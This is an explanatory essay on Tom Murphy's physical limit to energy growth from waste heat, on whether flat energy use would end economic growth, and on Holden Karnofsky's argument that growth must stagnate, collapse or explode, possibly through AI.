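# Tom Murphy's physical limits to energy growth and the debate over explosive economic growth

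## Murphy's calculation: growing energy use and the heat it leaves behind

Physical limits to growth are those that the laws of nature set on how large human activity can become, whatever people invent or are willing to pay. People usually look for these limits in energy use, since almost all human activity uses energy and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2025) quote the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko, who wrote as early as 1969 that, at the growth rates of the time, the heat people produce would become comparable to the energy coming from the Sun in less than two hundred years.

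The best-known modern version of this argument comes from Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California San Diego. According to UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits*, he trained as an astrophysicist and turned to planetary limits after teaching a class on energy and the environment. In 2011 he calculated that energy use growing 2.3% a year would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about four centuries, and he concluded that economic growth must end too. Ten years later Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, extended economic growth of 2% a year for about 8,200 years and compared the result with the number of atoms in the galaxy. He argued that because today's growth rate cannot last, people should take seriously the possibility of stagnation, collapse or an explosion of growth driven by AI. Both men project steady growth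 until it reaches a physical limit, but Murphy's limit, which concerns energy, arrives much sooner.

### Tenfold every century

Murphy published the calculation on 12 July 2011 as *Galactic-Scale Energy*, a post on his blog Do the Math. It begins with US energy use since 1650, which grew by about 2.9% a year. Growth by a constant percentage is exponential, because each year's increase is a percentage of a total that includes earlier increases. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate, which gives 24 years at 2.9% and 30 years at 2.3%.

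Most people have poor intuition for exponential growth. Murphy (2020), in the textbook *Energy and Human Ambitions on a Finite Planet*, imagines bacteria that double every ten minutes and fill a jar at midnight. The jar looks empty at 11 pm, when it is one sixty-fourth full, and is still only half full at 11:50. If the bacteria find three more jars of the same size, those will be full by 12:20.

Murphy lowered the historical annual growth rate of 2.9% to 2.3%, partly to avoid exaggerating and partly to make the arithmetic easy, since 2.3% growth multiplies energy use by ten every century. Growth can therefore continue for one century for each factor of ten between current energy use and a given limit.

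In the Do the Math post, Murphy starts from energy use of 12 terawatts (TW, a trillion watts) and first calculates when demand would exceed the available sunlight. Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, land covers 28% of the globe, and Murphy assumes that solar panels are 20% efficient. Panels on every square metre of land would then supply about 7,000 TW, nearly 600 times the starting level, and demand would reach that in 275 years. Perfect panels, which thermodynamics forbids, would supply five times as much, enough for another 70 years of growth. Covering the oceans as well would allow 55 more. By year 400, humanity would be using all the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Wind, hydropower and biomass would not raise this limit, because they draw on the same sunlight.

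Beyond this point, the collectors would have to be in space. A shell of perfect solar panels around the Sun, called a Dyson sphere, would sustain growth until year 1,350, but even a shell 4 mm thick at the distance of Earth's orbit would take a whole Earth's worth of material. The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars. Since energy use grows tenfold each century, demand would equal the output of the entire galaxy 1,100 years later, in about year 2,450.

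In *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 comment in *Nature Physics*, Murphy repeated the calculation with a starting demand of 18 TW. Demand then exceeds all the sunlight falling on Earth in just over 400 years, the Sun's whole output in about 1,300 years, and the galaxy's output 1,100 years after that. Raising the starting demand by 50% makes demand reach each limit only 18 years sooner.

Murphy points out that the galactic step is impossible, because light takes 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and the step would have to be completed in 1,100 years on his timeline. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate when the speed of light would end exponential growth. Suppose a civilisation uses all the light of every star inside a sphere of radius X. Its power grows with the cube of X, so for power to grow at a rate r, the edge of the sphere has to move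 outward at a speed of rX/3. That speed reaches the speed of light, c, when X = 3c/r. At 2.3% a year, X is about 130 light-years, the sphere contains a few tens of thousands of Suns' worth of starlight, and their formula puts the date roughly 1,800 years from now. Power could keep rising after that, but only with the cube of time, so the percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

### The heat balance

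Fusion, the merging of light atomic nuclei, could supply energy without sunlight by using the deuterium in seawater. Murphy argues that it would not remove the limit on energy growth, because nearly all the energy people use eventually becomes waste heat.

Earth can shed heat in only one way, by radiating infrared light into space. A warm surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero) and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. When the temperature is steady, the heat coming in equals the heat going out. Sunlight falls on a disc of area πR², where R is Earth's radius, while infrared leaves from the whole sphere, whose area is 4πR². So:

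πR²·F(1 − a) + P₀e^(rt) = 4πR²·σT⁴

Here F is the strength of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre. The albedo a, 0.293, is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects. P₀ is today's human power use, r its growth rate (0.023) and t the number of years from now. Dividing by πR², writing p₀ for P₀/πR² and solving for T gives the temperature of an Earth with no greenhouse gases. Murphy then adds 33 K for the greenhouse effect, a crude correction that he chose so as not to overstate it:

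T = [(F(1 − a) + p₀e^(rt)) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33 K

Today the sunlight term is 1,360 × 0.707, or 962 watts per square metre. Human power use of 18 TW, spread over the same disc, comes to 0.141 watts per square metre. The formula gives 255 + 33 = 288 K, or 15 °C, which is close to Earth's actual average surface temperature.

If T is 373 K, the boiling point of water, subtracting the 33 K of greenhouse warming leaves 340 K, and 4σ × 340⁴ is 3,031 watts per square metre. Sunlight supplies 962 of these, so waste heat must supply the other 2,069. That is about 14,700 times today's 0.141, or about 264,000 TW. Since 14,700 is about 10^4.17, energy use that grows tenfold each century would reach this level in 417 years.

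| Years from now | Energy use (TW) | Warming from waste heat | Surface temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18 | 0.01 °C | 15 °C |
| 100 | 180 | 0.1 °C | 15 °C |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.9 °C | 16 °C |
| 300 | 18,000 | 9 °C | 24 °C |
| 400 | 180,000 | 65 °C | 80 °C |
| 417 | 264,000 | 85 °C | 100 °C |

As with the jar, almost nothing changes for the first two centuries. Waste heat contributes little to present-day global warming. Balbi and Lingam estimate it at 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added.

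The date is hard to shift without changing the growth rate, because the time depends only on the logarithm of every other quantity. Nachtrieb and Smith independently calculated that the time to reach 373 K is about 10 divided by the growth rate, or 435 years at 2.3%. Their balance has no greenhouse term, which explains most of the difference from Murphy's result. Abbot, Malani and Boulanouar (2025) note in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* that shading the planet would not help much. In Murphy's formula, blocking out the Sun completely delays boiling by about 17 years.

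Murphy assumed that all of the energy becomes heat. When a reader of Do the Math asked about this, he could think of only small exceptions, such as light beamed into space or the energy stored in tall buildings. Even if nine-tenths of the energy left no heat behind, growth of tenfold a century would bring the heat to the same level a hundred years later.

### Where the energy comes from

The boiling result assumes that the energy comes from "some source other than sunlight" and that people use it on Earth's surface. Murphy stated this condition in the caption of his 2011 temperature graph, but it is easily lost. A summary on the economics blog Noahpinion goes from 2.3% growth to boiling without mentioning it. Murphy also left it out of his next Do the Math post, where he wrote that growth "in any form of technology" runs into a limit set by heat.

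The source of the energy matters because fossil fuels, fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in rock or water, so every watt they supply adds a watt of heat. Sunlight warms Earth whether or not anyone uses it. If a solar panel turns some of it into electricity and an oven turns the electricity into heat, the planet ends up with the heat it would have had anyway. The panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the paler ground beneath it would have reflected.

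Balbi and Lingam calculate this extra heat as (A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ) times the power produced, where A is the planet's albedo and Aₛ that of the panels. Perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels would add 0.3 watts of heat per watt of power, compared with one watt for fusion. They treat this as a lower bound, and real panels could add much more. A panel that converts a fifth of the light has to darken five times as much area as a perfectly efficient one to produce the same electricity, and over bright desert the advantage over fusion might disappear.

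The cap on the total is firmer, because even an Earth covered entirely in black panels cannot absorb more sunlight than arrives. Setting the albedo to zero in Murphy's formula, with no other source of heat, gives a temperature of about 311 K, or 38 °C. That would be catastrophic, though far below boiling, and further growth could not make it worse because there would be no more sunlight to collect. The energy supply therefore eventually limits growth on solar power. Using mirrors or panels in orbit to bring down extra light would raise that limit but also bring back the heat problem.

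Whether the surface would boil therefore depends on the energy source, but growth reaches a limit after about four centuries in either case. The two dates are close because boiling takes roughly twice as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, and energy use growing at 2.3% a year doubles in only 30 years. Leaving Earth would avoid both limits. Abbot and colleagues point out that the heat argument fails for a civilisation that has spread beyond Earth, and perhaps for one that only moves its power plants and industry into space.

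### How much heat is too much

Boiling is a generous threshold, since people would be in serious trouble long before it. Abbot and colleagues use the runaway greenhouse instead. As oceans warm, more water evaporates, and water vapour traps infrared. Past a certain point the planet can no longer radiate heat away as fast as it comes in, and the oceans keep evaporating. Climate models' estimates of the extra sunlight needed to trigger this range from 10% to more than 21%, probably because the models treat clouds differently. If waste heat acts like added sunlight, the time to the threshold is (1/r) × ln[f(1 − a)F/p₀], where f is that extra fraction. At 2.3% annual growth, this gives about 300 years whether f is 10% or 21%.

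The climate models are a useful check on Murphy's crude model. In his model, Earth's surface reaches boiling point when waste heat exceeds 200% of absorbed sunlight. That is ten to twenty times the amount required in the climate models, but it changes the date by only about a century.

Balbi and Lingam, who study how long any technological species could keep a planet like Earth habitable, also consider lower temperatures. One of their thresholds is about 6 °C of warming, which ecological models link to a collapse of biodiversity. Another is about 42 °C, at which a planet may start to lose its water. They conclude that with growth of around 1% a year, less than half Murphy's rate, habitable conditions last at most about 1,000 years from the start of exponential growth. For humanity they put that start at around 1800, so about 200 of those years have already passed. At Murphy's rate, his formula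 gives 6 °C of warming about 280 years from now.

### Whether energy use still grows like that

The physics holds up well, but the growth rate is less certain. Abbot and colleagues found that world energy use grew 2.07% a year from 1965 to 2020, and they attribute Murphy's higher figure to data he included from the first half of the twentieth century. At 2.07%, the surface would reach 373 K in about 470 years instead of 417, which is not an important difference.

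Energy use has grown more slowly in recent years. World energy supply rose 1.7% in 2025, to over 600 exajoules, or about 19 TW, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. The International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* puts demand growth at 1.3%, down from 2% in 2024. If growth stayed at 1.3%, it would take about 740 years to reach boiling.

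*Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich 2026), a paper mainly about the search for extraterrestrial civilisations, fits two curves to world energy use from 1965 to 2024. One is an exponential growing 2.01% a year, and the other is a straight line that adds about 0.24 TW every year. The two fits are statistically indistinguishable, but their long-term projections differ greatly. On the straight line, energy use takes more than a million years to reach Murphy's 264,000 TW. The line also implies that annual percentage growth should have fallen to about 1.2% by now. The 2025 figures are close to that, though a single year, with mild weather in some large countries, proves little.

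Three weeks after the original post, prompted by a reader, Murphy wrote *Does the Logistic Shoe Fit?* (2011), which acknowledged that US energy use had fallen below its earlier exponential trend from around 1980. He tried fitting logistic curves, which start out growing exponentially and then slow. One levelled off at 4.4 TW, compared with US use of about 3 TW at the time. Another, which treated energy as a finite stock of fuel, peaked in 2009 and then declined. Both fitted recent decades far better than the exponential did, and he declined to choose between them, writing "I'm not predicting the future". By 2022 he was writing that world growth had also been weakening for fifty years, which he took as support for his argument that growth does not go on forever.

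Murphy's calculation is a proof by contradiction. It assumes that energy use on Earth grows by a steady percentage each year and follows that growth for a few centuries. The result is impossible, so the assumption must fail at some point before then. In his 2011 post, Murphy called his own assumptions "deeply flawed" and made the absurdity of the result the point. In his 2022 comment, he described the extrapolation as "in no way meant to be taken as a prediction". The argument does not establish what will end the growth, or when.

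Murphy thinks it implausible that the world economy will ever grow large enough for waste heat to be a real concern. He considers it more realistic that energy use will peak and then decline, possibly within decades, because fossil fuels are a one-time store and few people expect population to keep growing for centuries. The heat formula does not support a peak that early.

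## Whether an end to energy growth would end economic growth

Murphy's heat calculation puts a limit on energy use, but a limit on the economy requires a further argument, because output can grow on flat energy use if people get more value from each unit of energy. In his 2022 comment, Murphy estimated that the world's energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of output, falls by 1.1% a year. Energy use grew by roughly 2% a year while intensity fell by roughly 1%, so gross world product (the world economy's annual output, adjusted for inflation) grew by about 3%. Economists use the term decoupling when output grows faster than the use of energy or materials. If energy use stopped growing, all further economic growth would have to come from decoupling.

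Murphy expects economic growth to end too, probably within a century of the end of physical growth. He first made the case in Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last* (2011), where he admitted that this conclusion is "not as direct a result of physics" as the limit on energy.

### How much further efficiency can go

Some decoupling comes from machines that do the same job with less energy. Refrigerators in 2011 used half as much energy as they did 35 years earlier, an improvement of 2% a year. Other machines have little room left to improve. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LEDs are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. If lighting kept improving tenfold per century, it would reach that limit before 2100.

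Heat engines, such as car engines and most power plants, matter more, because about two-thirds of US energy went through them when Murphy wrote. Thermodynamics caps their efficiency at (Tₕ − T꜀)/Tₕ, where Tₕ and T꜀ are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides in kelvin. An engine running between 1,500 K and room temperature could reach 80% at most. Real power plants reach 30–40%, and Murphy thinks engineers are unlikely to double that. Ideal heat pumps would cut the energy used for direct heating by nine-tenths, but direct heating is only a tenth of the total, so they would save only 9% overall.

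Murphy guesses that overall efficiency can double, or perhaps rise three- or fourfold. If it keeps improving at the current 1% a year, doubling will take 70 years and quadrupling 140. His guess may be low, since solar and wind power avoid heat engines, but a somewhat higher ceiling would extend the gains by only a few decades.

He also cites studies that cast doubt on decoupling. One found that much of Switzerland's apparent decoupling came from moving industry abroad. Such moves can distort a single country's figures, but they don't affect the 1.1% figure, which is global. Another found that people offset efficiency gains by using more energy, and concluded that output cannot grow while energy use falls. It studied economies that were free to use more energy, so it is weak evidence about what would happen under a cap.

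The efficiency argument's larger gap is that energy intensity also falls when people change what they buy. A video call can replace a flight, and a richer society may buy more counselling, art and software. Murphy accepts this but replies that some needs are fixed, because people have to eat and heating a litre of water by one degree will always take 4,184 joules. If those needs never shrink and energy use never grows, all economic growth has to come from the rest of the economy.

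### Whether essentials could become almost free

Suppose half of the economy depends heavily on physical resources when their supply stops growing, and total output continues to grow tenfold per century. The physical part would make up 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food, energy and materials would then cost people almost nothing relative to their incomes.

Murphy considers it absurd that essentials could shrink to a negligible share of income, because "one person could afford to buy them all and then raise prices". He expects their price to settle at some minimum share. In Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, he supposes that energy levels off at 5% of GDP (gross domestic product, a country's total output). Since energy is no longer growing, he reasons, the other 95% cannot grow either. In the 2022 comment he caps the non-physical part of the economy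 at 75%, which he calls arbitrary. Under these assumptions, the economy doubles once more after physical growth ends, then stops growing.

Noah Smith, a physicist turned economist, criticized this argument on his blog Noahpinion. He points out that air is essential, finite and free, yet nobody tries to corner the market in it. Anyone who tried to buy it all would drive up the price until they had to stop, and would probably lose money reselling it. The comparison is imperfect, because there is far more air than people can breathe, whereas energy under a cap would be scarce. But Smith is right that a low price does not make it profitable to buy up the whole supply.

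Farming is a better test, and Murphy chose the example himself. He argued in 2011 that food could not shrink to 1% of the economy while people ate as much as before, because farmers' pay would fall far behind everyone else's. But Pardey and Alston (2024), in *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box*, report that US farming's share of GDP fell from 17.4% in 1910 to 0.8% in 2018. Food did not become scarce, as farm output rose 4.6-fold between 1910 and 2007 with hardly any increase in total inputs. Farmers' pay did not have to collapse either, because most farmers left for other work and output per unit of farm labour rose almost 17-fold.

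So a falling share of spending need not mean a falling supply, and an essential good can drop below 1% of GDP without anyone buying it all. But the case has two weaknesses. First, households still spend a good deal on food. It took 12.9% of their budgets in 2024, only slightly less than the 13.3% in 2004, according to *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*, from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service (USDA ERS), although much of that money pays for processing, shops and restaurants. Second, and more importantly, the supply of food was growing. Between 1948 and 2023, US farms cut their labour by 76% and their land by 28% but more than doubled their use of purchased inputs such as energy, chemicals and seed, according to USDA ERS's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*. Farming therefore cannot show what happens when the supply of an essential input stops growing.

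The world economy has grown with almost no growth in land use. Abbot and colleagues found that land use grew only 0.07% a year between 1960 and 2016, while output per unit of land rose 3.85% a year. Part of that gain, however, came from adding other inputs to the same land. World use of every one of the 18 resources in their table, including energy, metals, timber and fresh water, rose.

Apart from these cases, Murphy's price argument is also flawed because his 50%, 5% and 0.5% are shares at constant prices. Suppose instead that the output of everything except energy rises tenfold while energy stays flat, and that energy becomes ten times as expensive relative to other goods. Energy still takes 5% of spending, so it never becomes nearly free, and people have ten times as much of everything else. In Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a 2012 post that recreates a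 dinner conversation with an economics professor, Murphy calls such a price rise "monetary inflation, but no real growth". But inflation is a general rise in prices, and here only energy has become more expensive while real output has grown. The economy can therefore grow even if energy's share of spending cannot fall below some minimum.

Abbot and colleagues go further and accuse Murphy of a category error, because GDP measures value, not a physical quantity. A new pill that prevents dementia, for example, could add enormous value while using very little energy. This is a good reply to Murphy's argument about efficiency ceilings, but a weaker one to his price argument, because he grants that money is not subject to physical law and bases his case on supply and demand.

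By the end of his dinner post, Murphy conceded that life could keep improving without an increase in energy use, perhaps for thousands of years, and that this would be a kind of growth. He doubted only that it could happen at 2% a year. Smith thinks this gives up the whole argument, because what Murphy prefers to call "development" is what economists mean by growth. They still disagree about the rate, which depends on how well an economy can produce more without using more energy.

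### How well other inputs can replace energy

Economists study this with production functions, formulas that give output for any combination of inputs. A common choice has a constant elasticity of substitution. With energy on one side and everything else on the other, it is:

Y = [θ(B·E)^ρ + (1 − θ)X^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, E is energy and B is how efficiently the economy uses it. X combines all other inputs, such as labour, machines and know-how, and θ is the weight of energy. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If σ is 0.5 and energy becomes 10% more expensive relative to other inputs, firms use about 5% less energy relative to those inputs.

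The table assumes that energy and its efficiency stay fixed while the other inputs grow without limit, starting from an economy in which energy accounts for 5% of income.

| Elasticity (σ) | Highest possible output | Energy's share of income once output has grown tenfold | Price of energy relative to output by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 20 times today's | 50% | 100 times today's |
| 1 | No maximum | 5% | 10 times today's |
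| 2 | No maximum | 1.6% | 3.2 times today's |

If the elasticity is below one, output has a ceiling proportional to B·E. With flat energy use, that ceiling rises only if efficiency keeps improving. If the elasticity is one or more, output has no ceiling, but growth still requires the other inputs to keep growing.

Energy gets more expensive relative to other goods in all three rows. In the first row, growth ends, as Murphy says it must, but because energy takes up almost all income rather than because it becomes almost free.

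Most available estimates put the elasticity below one, at least in the short run. Stern and Kander (2011), in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, estimated from 200 years of Swedish data that it is below one, which implies that scarce energy strongly constrains growth. As an article on the website Resilience explains, when inputs are hard to substitute, a fall in the relative price of one of them lowers its share of costs. Energy's small share of the economy therefore does not prove that an economy could easily do without more energy. The share may have fallen because energy became abundant, and if so it could rise again once supply stopped growing.

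Substituting for energy is easier over longer periods. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) found a very low short-run elasticity of substitution in US data, but also found that energy-saving technology advanced rapidly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, which made substitution significant in the long run. In their model of the world economy, in *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), this response keeps the cost shares of resources fairly stable, much as in the middle row of the table.

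In the formula, the oil shocks raised B. Murphy argues from efficiency ceilings that B cannot rise for ever, and fifty years of data is not enough to show whether he is right. But his ceilings apply to particular tasks. B also rises when people find ways to get what they want that use less energy, and nobody has derived a maximum for that from physics.

Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, reach a similar condition using a growth model in which waste heat damages the economy. If heat-saving technology improves more slowly than technology in general, long-run growth falls to the slower rate, which they put at 0.4% a year. If heat-saving technology does not improve at all, growth stops. Their dates are doubtful, since they report 1–2 °C of warming by 2100, more than ten times what Murphy's formula gives. They also assume that people would not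 invest more in saving heat as the damage grew, so the outcome would probably be better than their model suggests.

### How much growth flat energy would allow

Abbot, a geophysicist, and his co-author Malani, who works on law and economics, tried to put numbers on this. They began with an identity, an equation that is true by definition. Power use equals population times income per person, divided by the output that each unit of power yields. In growth rates for 1965 to 2020:

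2.07% (power) = 1.54% (population) + 1.73% (income per person) − 1.2% (output per unit of power)

If population and power use both stayed constant and output per unit of power kept rising as before, income per person could still grow 1.2% a year, about 69% of its historical rate of 1.73%. If power use stayed constant but population fell by 0.53% a year, income per person could keep growing at 1.73%. If population stayed constant and income per person kept growing at 1.73%, power use would grow by 0.53% a year, which would postpone a runaway greenhouse to about 1,500–2,000 years from now.

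The 1.2% is uncertain. A later table in the same paper implies faster output growth and gives 1.89% for nearly the same period. How long either rate could last matters more. At 1.2% a year, output per unit of power would rise 3.3-fold in a century, 11-fold in two and about 150,000-fold in a thousand years. If Murphy is right that only a doubling remains, the gains would run out in about 58 years at that rate. An 11-fold rise seems possible if people change what they buy, but a 150,000-fold rise is much harder to picture, and the identity gives no reason to expect it.

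Their second model tries to explain where productivity growth comes from. It uses total factor productivity, A, which measures how much output an economy gets from all its inputs together. A grows at the rate:

g_A = α·L^λ·A^(−β)

L is the number of workers, α is a constant and λ describes how much extra innovation extra workers bring. Abbot and colleagues set λ to one. β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as productivity rises. Abbot and colleagues took their range for β from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared research effort with results in different sectors and estimated β at 0.9 to 7.2.

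| β | What the value represents | Time until the heat limit (surface at 100 °C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | Median estimate across sectors | Under 100 years |
| 1.1 | Slightly above one | Under 200 years |
| 1.045 | Fits past productivity growth | About 300 years |
| 1.0 | Roughly, listed US companies | Over 1,000 years |
| 0.9 | Slightly below one | Never |

A small change in β moves the date from within two centuries to never. The reason lies in how Abbot and colleagues set up the calculation. They assumed that output, the workforce and the capital stock keep growing at their historical rates, and then worked out how much power the economy would need:

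g_P = (g_Y − g_A − θ_K·g_K − θ_L·g_L)/θ_P

Here g_Y, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of output, other capital and labour. The θs are the weights of the inputs, which Abbot and colleagues estimated from 66 countries' growth since 1965. The weight for power is 1.99%, so 1% more power adds 0.02% to output. The equation divides by this weight, which multiplies the numerator by 50. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower, power use has to grow about 5 percentage points a year faster to make up the difference.

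A real economy in that position would almost certainly grow more slowly rather than use that much energy. The "under 100 years" in the first row is best read to mean that output could not keep growing at its historical rate if ideas became harder to find that quickly. "Never" means that productivity improves fast enough to sustain that growth on its own. Abbot and colleagues warn against treating any of the dates as predictions. They also found that either a shrinking workforce or a faster-growing one can postpone the limit, the latter because more people produce more ideas.

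The same equation can also be used to estimate how output would grow if power stayed flat. With a weight of 1.99%, power growth of 2.07% a year adds only about 0.04 percentage points to annual output growth, so ending it would hardly matter. But this result follows largely from Abbot and colleagues' choice of a Cobb–Douglas production function, which fixes the elasticity of substitution at one. With enough machines and know-how, a Cobb–Douglas economy can produce any amount of output from any amount of energy, however small. Abbot and colleagues acknowledge that other economists have shown that such functions violate thermodynamics, and argue that a corrected version would be just as sensitive to its parameters. If the elasticity is below one, as in Sweden, power's 2% weight would rise as energy fell further behind the rest of the economy, and flat energy would reduce growth by far more than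 0.04 points.

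## Karnofsky's step from a limit on growth to a possible explosion

Holden Karnofsky avoids relying on the disputed link between energy and output by comparing the economy with the number of atoms available to it. In *This Can't Go On*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes, he starts from growth of 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest countries. At that rate the economy doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

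The argument comes from *Limits to growth* (2009), a post by the economist Robin Hanson on his blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson assumed faster growth, with the economy doubling every 15 years for 10,000 years. By the end, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

Karnofsky's count of atoms is generous. He takes a high estimate of the galaxy's mass and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom. He also assumes people can use the whole galaxy, although even light crosses less than a tenth of it in 8,200 years.

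Karnofsky mentions Murphy only in a parenthesis, as the source of a similar analysis that uses energy and reaches its limits sooner. He cites only the date at which energy demand would equal the galaxy's whole output, about 2,500 years from now, and does not mention boiling. Objections to Murphy's heat calculation, such as that industry could move into space, therefore do not affect Karnofsky's argument.

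### From the limit to three futures

Karnofsky's reasoning has four steps:

1. Growth of a few percent a year is recent. According to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, the world economy grew by less than 0.1% a year for 99% of human history and has grown by over 2% since about 1800.
2. Such growth cannot last another 10,000 years.
3. The future therefore probably holds stagnation (growth slows and ends), explosion (growth speeds up until it hits the limits) or collapse (a catastrophe after which the economy never regains today's growth).
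4. This century is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time, past and future, because today's rate can last at most another 82 centuries. The exception would be a future in which the economy repeatedly shrinks and regrows.

The limit allows about 234 doublings, enough for the economy to grow 3 × 10⁷⁰-fold, and an explosion would use them up faster. Karnofsky calculates that the economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20. Both bounds are loose, because they again assume access to the whole galaxy, and in 20 years nobody can get more than 20 light-years away. Hanson put the solar system at 10⁵⁷ atoms. A limit of one current world economy per atom would allow 189 doublings, which would take 189 years at one a year and under 16 years at one a month.

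The limit rules out constant growth for ever, at 2% or any other rate. It does not favour an explosion over a slow decline, since growth stays within the limit either way. One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *This Can't Go On* complained that the listed futures cover almost every possibility, so the list cannot be much evidence for anything. The complaint is a little harsh, because the list leaves out endless steady growth, which many people take for granted. But the limit does not rule out steady growth over the next century, since a century at 2% uses fewer than three of the 234 doublings.

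Karnofsky himself gives the limit a modest role. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he said his central claim is that AI could transform the world this century. He uses the points about how unusual the present is, including the atoms calculation, to answer people who find that claim too wild to consider. These points weaken the objection that nothing so dramatic ever happens, but the case for an explosion needs separate evidence.

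### Whether history points to an explosion

Karnofsky does not think stagnation is the most likely future, because growth has sped up over the long run. He cites David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Roodman, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE, when it was about $1.6 billion, to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. Without the random shocks that he also included, the model is:

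g = s·Y^B

Y is gross world product, g is its growth rate and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster, and output becomes infinite after 1/(B·g) years, where g is today's growth rate. Roodman estimated that B is about 0.55 and that output would become infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years.

Karnofsky interprets the result as the fastest growth possible before the economy reaches its limits, since nobody expects infinite output. In a discouraging precedent, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population in 1960, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Population growth peaked in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

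Roodman found that his model, too, has predicted faster growth since 1990 than the world has had. The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that the fit is getting worse with time. The model's median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, about twice the recent world average. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson, another colleague of Roodman's, worked out how much this matters by adjusting the model to start from lower rates and recalculating when growth would reach 30% a year.

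| Growth assumed for 2020 | Years until infinite output, from the formula | Davidson's date for 30% growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% (the model's own prediction) | 26 | 2043 |
| 3.5% (world average over the previous 20 years) | 52 | About 2075 |
| 2% (richest economies) | 91 | About 2110 or later |

Davidson also explains why the acceleration stopped. For most of history, more people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output fed more people. Around 1880, extra output stopped leading to more people, because richer people began to have fewer children. Davidson thinks economists' models that allow for this, and for ideas becoming harder to find, explain the steady growth since 1900 better than Roodman's model does. They predict that growth will gradually slow if population levels off, so without some new technology, the best guess is Karnofsky's stagnation.

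Ben Garfinkel questioned the older part of the record in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020). He fitted a similar equation to population estimates up to 1700 and got a range for the exponent of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which is compatible with no acceleration. He put little weight on this result because the data are poor. But he thought history might equally well consist of separate eras of foraging, farming and industry, each with its own pattern of growth. Roodman replied in the comments that he was open to this, but he pointed out that Hanson had also modelled history as separate eras and had still concluded that a jump to much faster growth was likely within a century.

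Karnofsky makes the same point in *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, where he accepts that his case would be somewhat weaker without a smooth acceleration. I think it would be a good deal weaker as a forecast, since Hanson had only two or three past transitions to extrapolate from.

The case for an explosion therefore rests mainly on AI. Karnofsky told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he does not expect runaway growth by default, because more resources no longer lead to more people. AI that could do all the research people do would restore the feedback, since more output would fund more computers, which could run more AI researchers. Davidson accepts this mechanism but adds that Roodman's curve cannot show when it will start. Vinding doubts that the mechanism would be enough for an explosion, because a million times as many programmers would soon run short of hardware and energy.

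Even if growth does accelerate, it may not end well. When Roodman added to his model natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a crash. He takes the infinities in his model as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could collapse as well as grow explosively.

### Slower growth, or more value per atom

A post on the Progress Forum, *This Can Go On, Pt. 1*, proposes a "simmer" scenario between stagnation and today's growth. The post accepts that 2% growth cannot last 8,200 years, but suggests that growth of 0.2–0.5% a year could last 25,000 years, by which time people could reach another galaxy. After that, the economy could grow with the cube of time as people spread outwards.

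According to the post, growth could stay above 0.5% for the whole period if each atom could support one of today's world economies. If each economy needed as many atoms as a human body, about 10²⁸, growth could be 0.26%. These rates seem too low because they imply a total of about 10⁵⁶ atoms, which is close to Hanson's count for the solar system. With the galaxy's 10⁷⁰ atoms, the rates would be about 0.64% and 0.39%, which helps the author's case.

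At 0.2% a year, the economy would double every 350 years. The author argues that so much continuing change would make any one century unlikely to fix the course of civilisation, but does not claim that this simmering is more likely than an explosion. The scenario is compatible with Karnofsky's claim about the fastest-growing centuries, since slower growth later would make this century stand out more. It also shows that growth can fall well below today's rate without stopping.

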